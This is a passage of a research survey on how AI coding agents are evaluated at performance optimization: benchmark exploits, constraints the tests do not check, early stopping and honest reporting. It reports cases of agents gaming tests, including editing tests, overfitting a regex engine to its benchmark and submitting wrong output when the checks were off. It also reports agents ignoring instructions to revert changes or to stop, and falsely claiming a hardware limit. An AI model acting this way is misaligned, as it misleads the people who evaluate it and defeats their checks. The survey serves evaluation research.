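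That is far below the 14.5% that SOL-ExecBench rejected, but it doesn't mean that agents cheated less on HPCAgent-Bench. The 54 cases are submissions that its automatic checks flagged as suspicious. Submissions that return saved answers often fail on fresh inputs, so they may never reach the inspection stage. SOL-ExecBench's figure also includes many kernels that used lower precision, and the two benchmarks tested different agents.

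Reviewing only suspicious cases can miss exploits that produce ordinary-looking speedups. Amazon's team reduced this risk by requiring a checklist review of every kernel it sent to the official site. On one task, a kernel that fell back on an existing library passed every automatic check but failed code review. The accepted replacement ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed, one of the worst results in the collection.

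### What strict testing costs

Honest agents need feedback to find real improvements. Budanaz and colleagues compared agents that could request scores with agents that saw no scores before their single submission. The agents without scores achieved speedups that were 14% lower on simple loops and 19% lower on scientific programs, and they solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the loop tasks. Using separate seeds for practice scores and the final grade is better than withholding scores, because the agent can still measure its progress.

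Hiding details of the task has a similar drawback. To prevent exploits on four problems, KernelBench-Verified withheld the exact input sizes and the distribution of values. Each problem then needed handwritten notes so that a model could still write a correct kernel. Hiding input sizes may also prevent good optimizations, since Lange and colleagues found that telling models the input size could improve their results.

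Some rules also ban legitimate techniques. SOL-ExecBench's ban on extra streams rules out some honest ways of running work in parallel. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect large language model kernels to gain little from such parallelism. Amazon's team banned kernels that time several versions of themselves on first use and keep the fastest, although ordinary software often does this. Removing this self-timing made one kernel 6% slower, but the agents soon recovered the lost speed.

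Thorough checks take computing time from the search for faster kernels. At first, tests with unusual inputs used about a quarter of the GPU time Amazon's agents reserved. The team then limited these tests mainly to kernels that set a new best for their task. After that, about 1 in 40 kernels got the tests, including 95% of the new bests.

The harness can be wrong too. For a time, Amazon's scorer accepted kernels that had run on only some of the required inputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors from 19 experiments. In one, a check reported that 100% of kernels had cheated when it hadn't tested any. Two of the errors hid real speedups. Running a known-good handwritten kernel through the whole process exposed four of the ten errors with little effort. Evaluators can also test their defenses by submitting known exploits.

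## Do agents respect constraints that the tests do not check?

The defenses in a harness mostly protect the score, but users also have requirements that no test checks. Agents meet these often but not reliably. In one large study, at least 90% of the existing GPU kernels that agents sped up still worked on input sizes the agents had never seen, compared with between 60% and 90% of the kernels they wrote from scratch. Stating a rule in the prompt helps with some models and tasks but not with others.

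### Three kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Examples | Ways to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Do not edit the tests; use only one language | Compare the files before and after; read the agent's code and the record of its actions |
| Implied requirement | Work on all valid inputs; keep precision and existing features | Run held-out inputs; use the code inside a real application |
| Professional norm | Write readable code that a maintainer would accept | Have someone review the whole change; count how many changes projects accept |

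Stated rules are the easiest to check. *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark of programming problems, compared three ways to catch cheating: looking for edited test files, running held-out tests and asking a language model to judge. The model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. Held-out tests matter more for implied requirements, because the code may contain no trick for a judge to notice and may still fail on an input that nobody tried.

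An agent told not to edit the tests may leave them alone because of the rule, or because it had no reason to edit them. To find out whether a rule has any effect, an evaluator has to run the same task with and without it.

### Kernels on inputs the agent never saw

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents meet an implied requirement on 196 kernel tasks for an AMD GPU. In 148 tasks, the agent speeds up a kernel written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. In 24, it speeds up a kernel in HIP, AMD's GPU language, and in the other 24 it writes a HIP kernel from scratch, given PyTorch code. Eight combinations of agent and model attempted each task three times, with up to an hour per attempt. The agents could see tests with several input sizes, so they had evidence that sizes vary.

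For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 read the original code and its tests and generated eight new input configurations. They included a batch of one item, sizes two to four times larger or smaller, awkward sizes such as 37 or 4,003, very long and thin matrices, and sizes from real language models. Some original kernels can't handle all of these either, so the team ran the original and the agent's version on the same inputs and calculated

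$$P(\text{agent's version correct} \mid \text{original correct})$$

If 20 original kernels work on the new inputs and 18 of the agent's versions also do, the result is 90%.

| Task type | Correct on visible inputs | Correct on new inputs, if the original was |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a HIP kernel | 95.8–100% | 93.6–100% |
| Speed up a Triton kernel | 97.7–100% | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch | 69.4–100% | 59.7–90.3% |

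Each range covers the eight combinations. Cursor, a commercial coding agent, did best on the HIP kernels when running Claude Opus 4.7 and on the Triton kernels when running GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Codex, also running GPT-5.3-Codex, did best on the kernels written from scratch.

Cursor with GPT-5.4 had the worst result on new inputs, with 8 to 11 of its 24 kernels failing in each run. New inputs probably caused only 1 to 4 of those failures, because about 7 of the kernels never compiled. Younesian and colleagues report a drop of up to 40% on new inputs, which overstates the effect because the percentage seems to count the kernels that never compiled. About 2 of Codex's kernels failed on new inputs per run, although all of them had worked on the visible inputs.

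Many of the broken kernels had a fixed limit taken from the visible tests. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that made one operation 9.6 times faster, but it reserved space for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when an input had 64. A kernel by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was 28.9 times faster but couldn't handle more than 32 channels. Another of Claude Code's kernels ran on a new size without an error, so a user would get no warning that its results were off by as much as 4.7.

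When the kernels worked on new inputs, they kept most of their speedup, and some sped up even more than on the visible inputs. The optimizations were usually real, even where the surrounding code handled too few kinds of input. An agent that edits a working kernel starts with code that already handles many sizes, while an agent that writes one from scratch has to think of those sizes itself. PyTorch also accepts a wide range of sizes, so the comparison was probably stricter for kernels written from scratch.

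### Precision and missing features

Many benchmarks can't detect this kind of failure because they test each kernel at only one input size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tested a remedy on 24 kernels, 9 of which had bugs. It ran each kernel on random inputs of varied sizes and compared the outputs with a high-precision reference. This method caught all 9 buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The result shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how often agents write such bugs, because the set was small and deliberately assembled.

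Numerical precision is also hard to check with a simple tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports that KernelBench's check accepts an output of all zeros on 4 of 60 Level 1 problems because the correct values are so close to zero. One kernel with a measured 283x speedup had filled in only 0.3% of its output. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each kernel inside the full software that serves an AI model and measures the model's accuracy. This catches errors that affect users, though it could still miss a small loss of precision.

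Failing an implied requirement is usually not a sign of cheating. Zhao and colleagues rarely found deliberate exploits in the programs they inspected. A more typical failure was a database that handled each type of command correctly but failed on queries that combined them, although the specification required such queries. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Adding tests for such combinations to the visible set shrank the gap between visible and held-out scores from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on a compiler task. More tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed.

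### A regex engine and a hidden benchmark

*The benchmarkpocalypse*, by Luu, describes in full how the regex engine overfitted to its benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the engine with almost no supervision. Luu had told it not to overfit to rebar, the public benchmark suite it used to measure its progress. After two weeks the engine roughly matched the Rust language's regex library, which is among the fastest, and after four weeks it appeared to be 1.4 times as fast as that library.

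Luu then tried the engine on benchmarks that the agent hadn't used, those for the search tool ripgrep. It was 10 times slower than Rust's library, not counting searches that took too long to finish. Luu told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out benchmark. After the agent worked on it further, the engine was 2.4 times slower than Rust's library on that benchmark, or 4 times slower on the searches that Luu thought mattered most.

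The agent had also broken a more specific instruction to run rebar's benchmarks as published. It had changed the interface in a way that allowed extra optimizations. Correcting this took the engine from 1.4 times faster than Rust's on rebar to 1.5 times slower. Luu later found more shortcuts, including a search that returned the number of matches without reading the text.

This case shows that a strong 2026 model can overfit for weeks despite an instruction not to. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that the news of a hidden benchmark caused the improvement, since the agent kept working after the message and the extra time alone might have helped. A controlled experiment would copy the engine at the point of the message, give several agents the same additional time and tell only half of them about the benchmark. Luu has seen mentioning a hidden benchmark work before but isn't sure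 that it generalizes. He also warns that the post was written hastily and may contain wrong numbers.

### Edited tests in Anthropic's hiring exercise

In January 2026 Anthropic published an old version of its performance hiring test and invited people to beat Claude's best result. The best score it listed for Claude was 1,363 clock cycles, where lower is better. Within days, Anthropic (2026) added a section headed "Warning: LLMs can cheat" to the repository's instructions. Every solution from the first day that scored below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had modified the tests to make the problem easier.

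Anthropic's example resembles a debugging mistake. The simulated chip can support several cores, but the exercise deliberately sets the number to one. A model finds the multicore support, writes a parallel version and gets no speedup. It then treats the core count as a bug and raises it. The people who submitted these solutions may not have noticed the change.

Anthropic now recommends telling the agent not to change the tests folder. It also asks people to run a command before submitting that lists any changes to that folder. Its warning about cheating covers only the most impressive scores from one day, so it doesn't show how common cheating is.

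### Does the wording of a rule matter?

Several small experiments have varied the rule while keeping the optimization task the same. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, explicitly banning the obvious cheat, copying the finished model instead of training one, did not reduce o3's cheating on the training task. A warning of disqualification did, but o3 went back to cheating when the task was rewritten as a casual request from a colleague.

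*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested six prompt wordings on a simplified version of this task, where the model only had to propose a plan and code. With the basic prompt, o3 proposed a cheat 98% of the time, and adding "Please don't cheat" made little difference. It cheated clearly less often when the prompt listed copying the reference solution as an example of what not to do. A very similar instruction had failed in the other experiment, so neither result is a reliable guide to writing prompts. The Claude models tested almost never cheated on this task with any of the wordings.

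*When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested whether four models from 2025 would cheat when told to sort lists within a time limit. None cheated when the limit was achievable. When it could not be met, GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12 runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2. An explicit ban on modifying the tests, time limits or evaluation logic reduced cheating by Claude and Gemini but had no visible effect on the other two. GPT-5 mini sometimes sorted the test lists in advance and reasoned that this was allowed because it hadn't modified the tests. The researchers ran each condition only once and used prompts meant to provoke cheating, so the exact counts mean little.

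A more recent study, *Why do models task game*, has better controls. The agent must make a chart renderer draw in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture. A local script checks both requirements, but the automatic tests that decide whether the code goes live check neither. In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed this gap and submitted a version that drew the wrong picture. One took 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7% of its output matched the original.

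The researchers restarted that run many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the automatic test was working again, the cheating stopped. A similar notice that the test was still switched off had little effect, so the model was responding to the check and not to a reminder of the rule. Similarly, in the regex case, the agent seemed to respond better to being told about a hidden benchmark than to being asked not to overfit.

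Agents also break rules when doing so gains them nothing. The same task required them to undo their changes if they missed the target, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code kept theirs. In its reasoning, DeepSeek objected that reverting would lose its progress. When a notice said the project had been dropped and needed no further work, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept optimizing. Gemini did so even when told to end the task immediately.

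### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Speed benchmarks rarely score readability, but open-source projects provide some evidence about it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes proposed by agents with 1,130 proposed by humans. Projects accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the humans'. The agents' changes were longer, with a median of about 130 changed lines compared with 81, although both groups typically edited three files and used similar kinds of optimization.

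A performance engineer is also expected to measure the effect of a change. When proposals included evidence that the change worked, agents used benchmarks less often than people (46.1% against 57.2%) and relied more on reasoning about the code. That gap had closed by the end of the study, in June 2026. In both groups, only about half of the proposals with evidence included a performance figure.

Agents' lower acceptance rate may partly reflect how much projects trust them rather than the quality of their code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found no link between whether a project accepted an agent's performance fix and the fix's type, description, tests or measurements. Acceptance did vary with the agent's record in that project, how the project treated other agents' changes, and whether the fix removed or added code. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), a pilot for the larger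 comparison, found that agents' and humans' changes had similar effects on the length and complexity of the code.

Reviewing the whole change is a more direct measure. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The tasks weren't specifically about speed, and agents have improved a lot since then.

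### When specialization is what the user wants

Code that works well for only one workload can still be useful. If a company's model always processes 32 rows at a time, a kernel limited to 32 rows may be all it needs. Luu worked on Bing's search index, which contained several custom compilers because different parts of the system needed different trade-offs. Few companies could afford such work before, but agents have made it much cheaper. In a later post, Luu quotes the engineer Marc Brooker, who considers software fitted to a particular workload "a very likely outcome". Even the overfitted regex engine beats Rust's library on some kinds of search.

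Specialization relies on a fact that will still be true when people use the program, such as the size of a model's layers, while overfitting relies on something that is true only of the test. Human engineers have overfitted too. Sun, a former computer maker, found a compiler optimization that made one program in a standard benchmark suite 12 times faster but was of little use to customers who ran other software.

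By this standard, the kernels with hard-coded dimensions that reviewers cleared in *KernelBench-Verified* were reasonable, because the task specified those dimensions. The 32-row kernel in AgentKernelArena is harder to defend, because the visible tests used several input sizes and gave no reason to think 32 rows was a permanent limit. A safer design would use the fast code for up to 32 rows and slower, general code for larger inputs.

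Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by saying which inputs the program must handle and which of those it must handle quickly. Without that information, a human engineer could ask the user. An agent in a benchmark usually can't, but it can still write general code or state clearly which inputs its code is limited to.

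## How far do agents search before they stop?

Agents often stop optimizing when they could still make large improvements. In the best-documented case, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up early on Anthropic's hiring test and improved further only after Hume told it what score was achievable.

### The simulated chip

The score on this test is the number of clock cycles the program takes on the simulated chip, so timing noise doesn't affect it. In each cycle the chip can do up to 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, 6 vector operations on eight numbers each, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores to memory and 1 flow operation, such as choosing between two values. It does arithmetic only on data in its scratchpad, a small memory that holds 1,536 numbers and that the programmer has to manage by hand. Instructions in the same cycle can't use one another's results, so the programmer must find enough independent instructions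 to keep every part of the chip busy.

The program sends 256 numbers down a binary tree, in which each node holds a value and leads to two nodes below it. At each node, the program combines the number with the node's value and scrambles the result with a fixed formula. The number then goes left if the scrambled result is even and right if it is odd. Each number takes 16 steps. The tree has only 11 levels, so after reaching the bottom the number returns to the top and passes through the first five levels again.

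The starting code performs one operation at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. A programmer's blog post, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), describes the steps that reduced this to 1,218:

| Change | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Vector operations, with independent instructions packed into the same cycle | 2,107 |
| Load the top node's value only once | 1,860 |
| Load both values on the second level once and choose between them | 1,722 |
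| Do the same for the third level | 1,655 |
| Do the same for the fourth level, and process the numbers in a better order | 1,548 |
| Shorten the setup | 1,498 |
| Use the idle ordinary arithmetic units for vector work | 1,240 |
| Keep more work running in parallel at the end | 1,218 |

After the first of these changes, the program seems to have almost no room left. Each of the 256 numbers needs a node value at each of its 16 steps, and the chip can load two values per cycle, so the loads alone take

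$$\frac{256 \times 16}{2} = 2048 \text{ cycles}$$

Better packing can't get below that limit, but the program can use fewer loads. In the first step all 256 numbers are at the top node, so one load can serve them all. In the second step there are only two possible node values, so the program can load both and pick the right one for each number. Handling the top four levels this way halves the number of loads, which lowers the limit from 2,048 cycles to about 1,024.

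The method needs more cycles further down the tree, because each level has twice as many values to choose from and the chip can perform only one flow operation per cycle. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, another programmer's analysis, explains that vector operations can do some of the choosing instead. The right mix can bring the total below 1,000 cycles, but it is hard to find because the choice of instructions and their order affect each other.

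### Where Claude Opus 4.5 stopped

Hume gave an early Opus 4.5 model a two-hour version of the test, which starts from better code that takes 18,532 cycles. The model removed the first bottlenecks, made all the common small optimizations and passed Anthropic's threshold in under an hour. It then stopped, treating memory bandwidth as an insurmountable limit. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. Hume doesn't give the model's score at that point, but the description fits the 2,048-cycle limit on loads.

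When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it thought for a while and found the trick. It then kept debugging and tuning. After two hours, its score matched the best any person had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

Anthropic published these scores with the test in January 2026:

| Cycles | Model | Time and setup |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's test-time compute harness |
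| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human in 2 hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

A program that loads every node value separately can't score below 2,048, so all the runs except Opus 4's must have found some way to avoid loads. Opus 4 may never have found one, despite working for many hours.

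Opus 4.5 improved only modestly with more time. Another nine and a half hours in the harness reduced its count by 6%, from 1,579 to 1,487. The improved harness reduced it by a further 8%, though that run also lasted many hours. Hume doesn't explain how either harness works, and says only that the improvement was not specific to this test.

### Scores since the test became public

Several people have since tried the test with newer models. A blogger let GPT-5.4 work on it in OpenAI's Codex with very little guidance (*Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*). *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to evaluate AEvo, a system in which one agent repeatedly revises the instructions and tools of the agent doing the search. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a public leaderboard for the test and gives reference scores in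 *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. Its *Puzzles* page lists 667 players and 14,165 runs for the challenge.

| Cycles | Who or what | Time and setup |
|---|---|---|
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | One 3-hour run |
| 1,523 | GPT-5.4 | About 2 hours |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | 48 hours, working iteratively |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run |
| 1,347 | GPT-5.4 | The 2-hour session above, continued |
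| 1,280 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Starting from GPT-5.4's program |
| 1,218 | Human blogger | No time limit |
| 1,138 | AEvo, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 | Best of three runs of up to 100 rounds |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run |

Anthropic has said that the best human score is substantially better than 1,363 but has not disclosed that score, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

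Paradigm warns that its reference scores are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. A bigger problem with comparing old and new models is that blog posts have explained how to avoid the loads since early 2026, so later models may have learned the trick in training. Fable 5's score shows that it can write an excellent program for this chip, but not that it would question a false limit on an unfamiliar chip.

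### Three redesigns

Anthropic wants its test to distinguish between strong candidates even when they use AI, so Hume has had to redesign it as models have improved. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by leaving the work to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the candidates within the original four-hour limit.

For the first redesign, Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. Hume also added features to the chip and removed its multiple cores, which Claude already knew how to use. The time limit fell from four hours to two, mainly because long tests were hard to schedule. This version lasted several months, until Opus 4.5.

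Some colleagues then suggested banning AI or requiring candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. Hume rejected both ideas. People typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, so someone trying to guide Claude would always be behind it.

The second redesign used a problem from Hume's own work, which was to rearrange a table of data on a chip without several accesses competing for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead of the data, an approach Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume ruled that out, the model made progress but found the most efficient solution only when given a longer thinking budget. Hume thinks the problem was too familiar, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with it and Claude had plenty of examples to learn from.

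For the third redesign, Hume gave up realism and borrowed from programming games by the studio Zachtronics, where players write tiny programs with an unusual and very limited set of instructions. Candidates solve a set of such puzzles in as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools and must decide whether to spend time building their own. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, and Hume's colleagues could outperform the model on the full set. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work.

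The evidence is too weak to conclude that the puzzles test skill while the original task tests persistence. Opus 4.5 may have lacked the skill for the puzzles, or it may have stopped too soon again. Hume doesn't report telling it what score was achievable on them or letting it run for much longer.

### False beliefs about the limit

If Opus 4.5 stopped because of the load limit, it probably did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly treated the number of loads as fixed. People can make the same kind of mistake. The programmer who reached 1,218 cycles calculated that the arithmetic alone would take at least 1,092 cycles, assuming 16 operations per number per step, and expected little further gain. Fable 5 reached 999 cycles. The programmer's calculation was correct for the method it described, as the programmer noted, but another method can need fewer operations.

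*KernelArc* (2026) argues that an agent working alone is especially likely to make this mistake on hard kernels. The agent keeps refining one program, and when the gains stop, it can mistake the limit of that approach for the limit of the hardware. KernelArc therefore runs several agents that start with different strategies and share what they have tested.

An agent may also stop because it doesn't know which code is slow. Deng and colleagues found that agents often skip profiling or use Python's built-in profiler, which doesn't show what happens inside compiled code. In one NumPy task, 80% of the running time was spent creating individual values in C code. Without this information, an agent would stop at the first shortcut it found in Python. With a profiler that also covers compiled code, GPT-5.1 wrote a specialized C kernel that made the operation 5.87 times faster.

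PerfAgent, the workflow that Deng and colleagues built, gives the agent a short profiler summary before it starts. Whenever the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent tests and profiles the new code, reports the results and prompts the agent to improve the code further, up to five times. It then keeps the fastest correct version.

On GSO, the average speedup rose from 2.5 after the first submission to 6.4 after the fifth. Because GSO also uses hidden tests, the gain can't all be overfitting to the visible workload. GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 39.2% of tasks with PerfAgent, compared with 19.6% in the OpenHands harness. PerfAgent also did better than the best of five independent attempts and cost less, so the extra information seems to have mattered more than the extra attempts.

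### When the budget runs out

Sometimes an agent stops because it has run out of time or money. On SWE-fficiency, Deng and colleagues capped spending at $5 per task, and most runs reached the cap within one or two submissions, often after a long exploration of the code. The average speedup then leveled off. A reader who saw only the final scores could easily think the agent had run out of ideas.

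GLM 5.2's results on the take-home are consistent with the time budget limiting its performance. Its solution took 1,990 cycles after three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours, but the longer run also used an iterative setup, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference.

Cui and colleagues tested whether a new session could continue after an agent had stopped on PERFOPT-Bench. The first agent wrote a summary of what it had tried, what had worked and why it had stopped. A new session of either the same agent or a different one then started with that summary and the partly optimized code. The agents were GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

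| Program | First agent | Second agent | Speedup after first | Speedup after second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engine | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 1.57 | 3.90 |
| Data engine | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 1.65 | 2.22 |
| Data engine | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| Data engine | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 2.39 | 3.29 |
| Machine learning runtime | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 10.76 | 15.28 |
| Machine learning runtime | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10.39 | 10.57 |
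| Machine learning runtime | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 7.78 | 9.34 |
| Machine learning runtime | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 9.60 | 17.14 |

The second session helped in all eight cases, including the four where the same agent continued its own work. So the first agent had stopped before reaching the limit of its ability. The experiment doesn't show why the second session helped. That session added to the budget, cleared the agent's memory of a long conversation and supplied a written summary, and Cui and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

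Restarting may also matter less than luck. In the main PERFOPT-Bench experiment, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made the same data engine 23.2 times faster in a single session, while none of the four relays on that program got beyond 3.9 times. Unless the conditions differed importantly, a fresh attempt from the original code could have sped the program up far more than a second session on a poor first attempt.

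The same uncertainty affects comparisons between harnesses. GPT-5.5 made the data engine 11.1 times faster in OpenCode but only 3.0 times faster in Codex. A harness can influence when a model stops, for example through its instructions and how it handles long conversations. But each result is from one run, and a more careful comparison found smaller effects. When Budanaz and colleagues ran two models in several harnesses on 20 kernels, no harness produced significantly faster code than Claude Code. Still, the PERFOPT-Bench differences show that a low speedup is poor evidence that a model lacks the skill to do better.

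Agents can also sometimes do better without a larger budget. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) tested a team of agents whose supervisor changes their roles whenever progress stalls. On four GPU kernel tasks, the team beat strong single-agent systems that used the same number of tokens. Each main setting had only two runs, but the results suggest that agents often waste part of their budget on approaches that have stopped working.

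### Small variations on one idea

An agent can keep working for hours without searching very far. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports an example using OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly shows a model some of its earlier solutions, asks for a better one and measures the result. With Gemini 3 Pro, OpenEvolve reduced the take-home from 147,734 cycles to 2,160 in 15 rounds, which took about half an hour and cost $3. Another 30 rounds over two hours reached only 2,156.

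Both results are just above the 2,048-cycle limit on loads, so the search was probably making small improvements to programs that still loaded almost every value. Scores also repeated exactly, with five of the 45 rounds scoring 2,160 and three scoring 2,156. The setup may have made this worse, because the model saw its best earlier programs and their scores but no record of which parts of the chip were busy. Such a record would have shown that loads were the bottleneck.

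Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained even less from the same setup. It hadn't improved on the starting code after 20 rounds, when usage limits slowed the experiment. In Anthropic's harness, the model reached 1,548.

Data scientist Max Woolf met a milder version of the problem when using agents to write fast code in the Rust programming language. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write a new version of UMAP, an algorithm that condenses complex data into a few dimensions. Woolf told the agent to keep going until the benchmarks stopped improving and the code was "as fast as it can be", but it adjusted a few parameters, gained little speed and stopped.

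Woolf then changed the prompt to require the agent to make every benchmark at least 1.2 times faster without tampering with the benchmarks. The agent also had to measure the original speed first and compare its results with the original after every round. This time it reached the target and kept going, stopping only when a target was infeasible. Woolf has since used similar methods with newer models and reports total speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the type of program.

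The target wasn't the only difference between the two prompts, so it may not explain all of the improvement. Regular measurements could have helped just as much. In a later prompt, posted under the name minimaxir, Woolf addressed the narrow search directly by warning that traditional approaches would fail and encouraging the agent to invent completely new algorithms. The prompt also allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5%, so some of the speed could come from slightly less accurate results.

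### What a hint reveals

The number Hume gave Opus 4.5 didn't describe a technique, and the model then found the trick without further help. It therefore already had the necessary skill, and the weak point was its decision to stop. The agent also falsely claimed that it had reached the limit, which is a problem for honest reporting, but a more persistent agent would have discovered the error for itself.

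Hume's message did more than reveal that a better program existed. It also gave the model a target and set it working again. Other cases give some idea of how much each of these matters:

- **A request to continue** sometimes helps. GPT-5.4 kept ending its turn early on the take-home, although the blogger had told it not to stop until it got below 1,000 cycles. Typing "keep going" was enough to restart it, and it improved to 1,347 before it got stuck. Deng and colleagues found such requests insufficient, because without a concrete target an agent tends to stop again after a marginal change.
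- **A target** can help even if it contains no information about the limit. Woolf chose 1.2 times without knowing what was possible, and the agent went past it.
- **Measured scores** also keep agents working. The agents that Budanaz and colleagues tested without scores, which wrote slower programs, also spent about 40% less on tokens than agents with scores and unlimited submissions. Some of the saving may come simply from not requesting scores. Allowing several submissions instead of one made no difference as long as the agents could see their scores.

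On some kinds of task, agents stop too late rather than too early. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when coding agents first had a correct patch on three benchmarks and how long they continued. In the main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of an agent's steps came after it had solved the task. It spent most of those steps checking its work and exploring, and sometimes a later edit broke the solution. So agents seem to be bad at judging when they have finished, rather than generally unwilling to continue. This matters in performance engineering because an optimization task has no passing test to mark the end.

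An evaluator could measure this weakness by scoring each agent twice, once when it stops by itself and again after it is told what speed is achievable. The target must be realistic, because in the earlier experiment with sorting tasks, agents that never cheated under an achievable time limit often cheated under an impossible one.

In ordinary work, nobody may know what is achievable, but a good question can sometimes prompt an agent to search further, as a known target would. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that was adapting an attention kernel to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Its first version ran at 0.29 times the speed of the existing software. One round of changes raised this to 0.68, but the next three brought it only to 0.78. By then the kernel used fewer cycles than the existing one, so the remaining gap had to come from somewhere else. When asked where the time was going,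 the agent profiled the whole call instead of just the kernel. It found that the program was waiting for data to be copied on the host computer, and fixing this closed the gap.

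## Do agents report honestly what they achieved and where they stopped?

Coding agents often overstate what they have achieved, but they usually admit to a shortcut when asked for a report. There is little evidence from optimization work, because most benchmarks score the code and discard what the agent wrote about it.

### What an honest report contains

An honest report on a performance task lets the reader repeat the result and decide what to try next. It contains:

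- the speedup of the final code over a named base program, timed again after the last change
- the conditions, such as the machine, the inputs, the compiler settings and the number of runs
- any shortcut, including a broken rule or an input that the program no longer handles
- what the agent tried without success
- why it stopped, and whether it has proved any limit it mentions or only suspects one

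Timing the final code again guards against gains that came from a lucky measurement, as some in the NanoGPT speedrun did.

An agent that claims a limit should state the assumptions behind it. For example, the 2,048-cycle limit on Anthropic's hiring test holds only for programs that load every node value separately.

The handover notes in the relay experiment by Cui and colleagues come close to this standard. The first agent had to list its objective, the edits and commands it tried, the measured results, which changes helped and which didn't, and its remaining ideas. Those ideas are more useful to the next engineer than a claim that no gains remain. However, the agent was not required to report any shortcuts it took.

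### Mistakes and claims against the evidence

A false report may be an honest mistake, as when an agent times a program once, gets a lucky result and has no evidence that its claim is wrong. An agent that reports only the fastest of the 20 runs it has seen does have such evidence, from the other 19.

A transcript of an agent's commands and their output can show which evidence the agent received. It usually can't show intent, because an agent may lose track of an early result during a long session. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this difficulty in a task that allowed only a few PyTorch operations. Models often used forbidden operations, and it was unclear whether they did so to score higher or because they had forgotten the rule.

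NIST, the US standards agency, treats a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the agent understood, because the score is invalid either way. To judge whether the agent was honest, though, an evaluator also has to know what the agent had seen.

Many doubtful claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that the record contradicts from claims that go further than the record supports. If an agent tests one input and reports a threefold speedup on all inputs, the claim is unsupported, though it may be true.

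The agent's actions can also mislead an evaluator who ignores the report. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model coding tasks with contradictory tests. A label based only on the model's actions marked nine runs as false claims of success, but in all nine the model had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit in its report.

The table applies these distinctions to a program that takes 10 seconds, with a variation of about 3% between runs.

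| Case | What the transcript contains | What the agent reports | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain reported accurately | 20 runs of the new version, averaging 5.0 s | "2× faster on this machine, average of 20 runs" | Honest |
| Noise reported as gain | 20 runs averaging 10.0 s, the fastest 9.7 s | "3% faster" | False, and the agent had evidence against it |
| Shortcut disclosed | Code that saves the test's answers and takes 0.1 s | "100× faster, but only on inputs it has already processed" | Honest report, invalid score |
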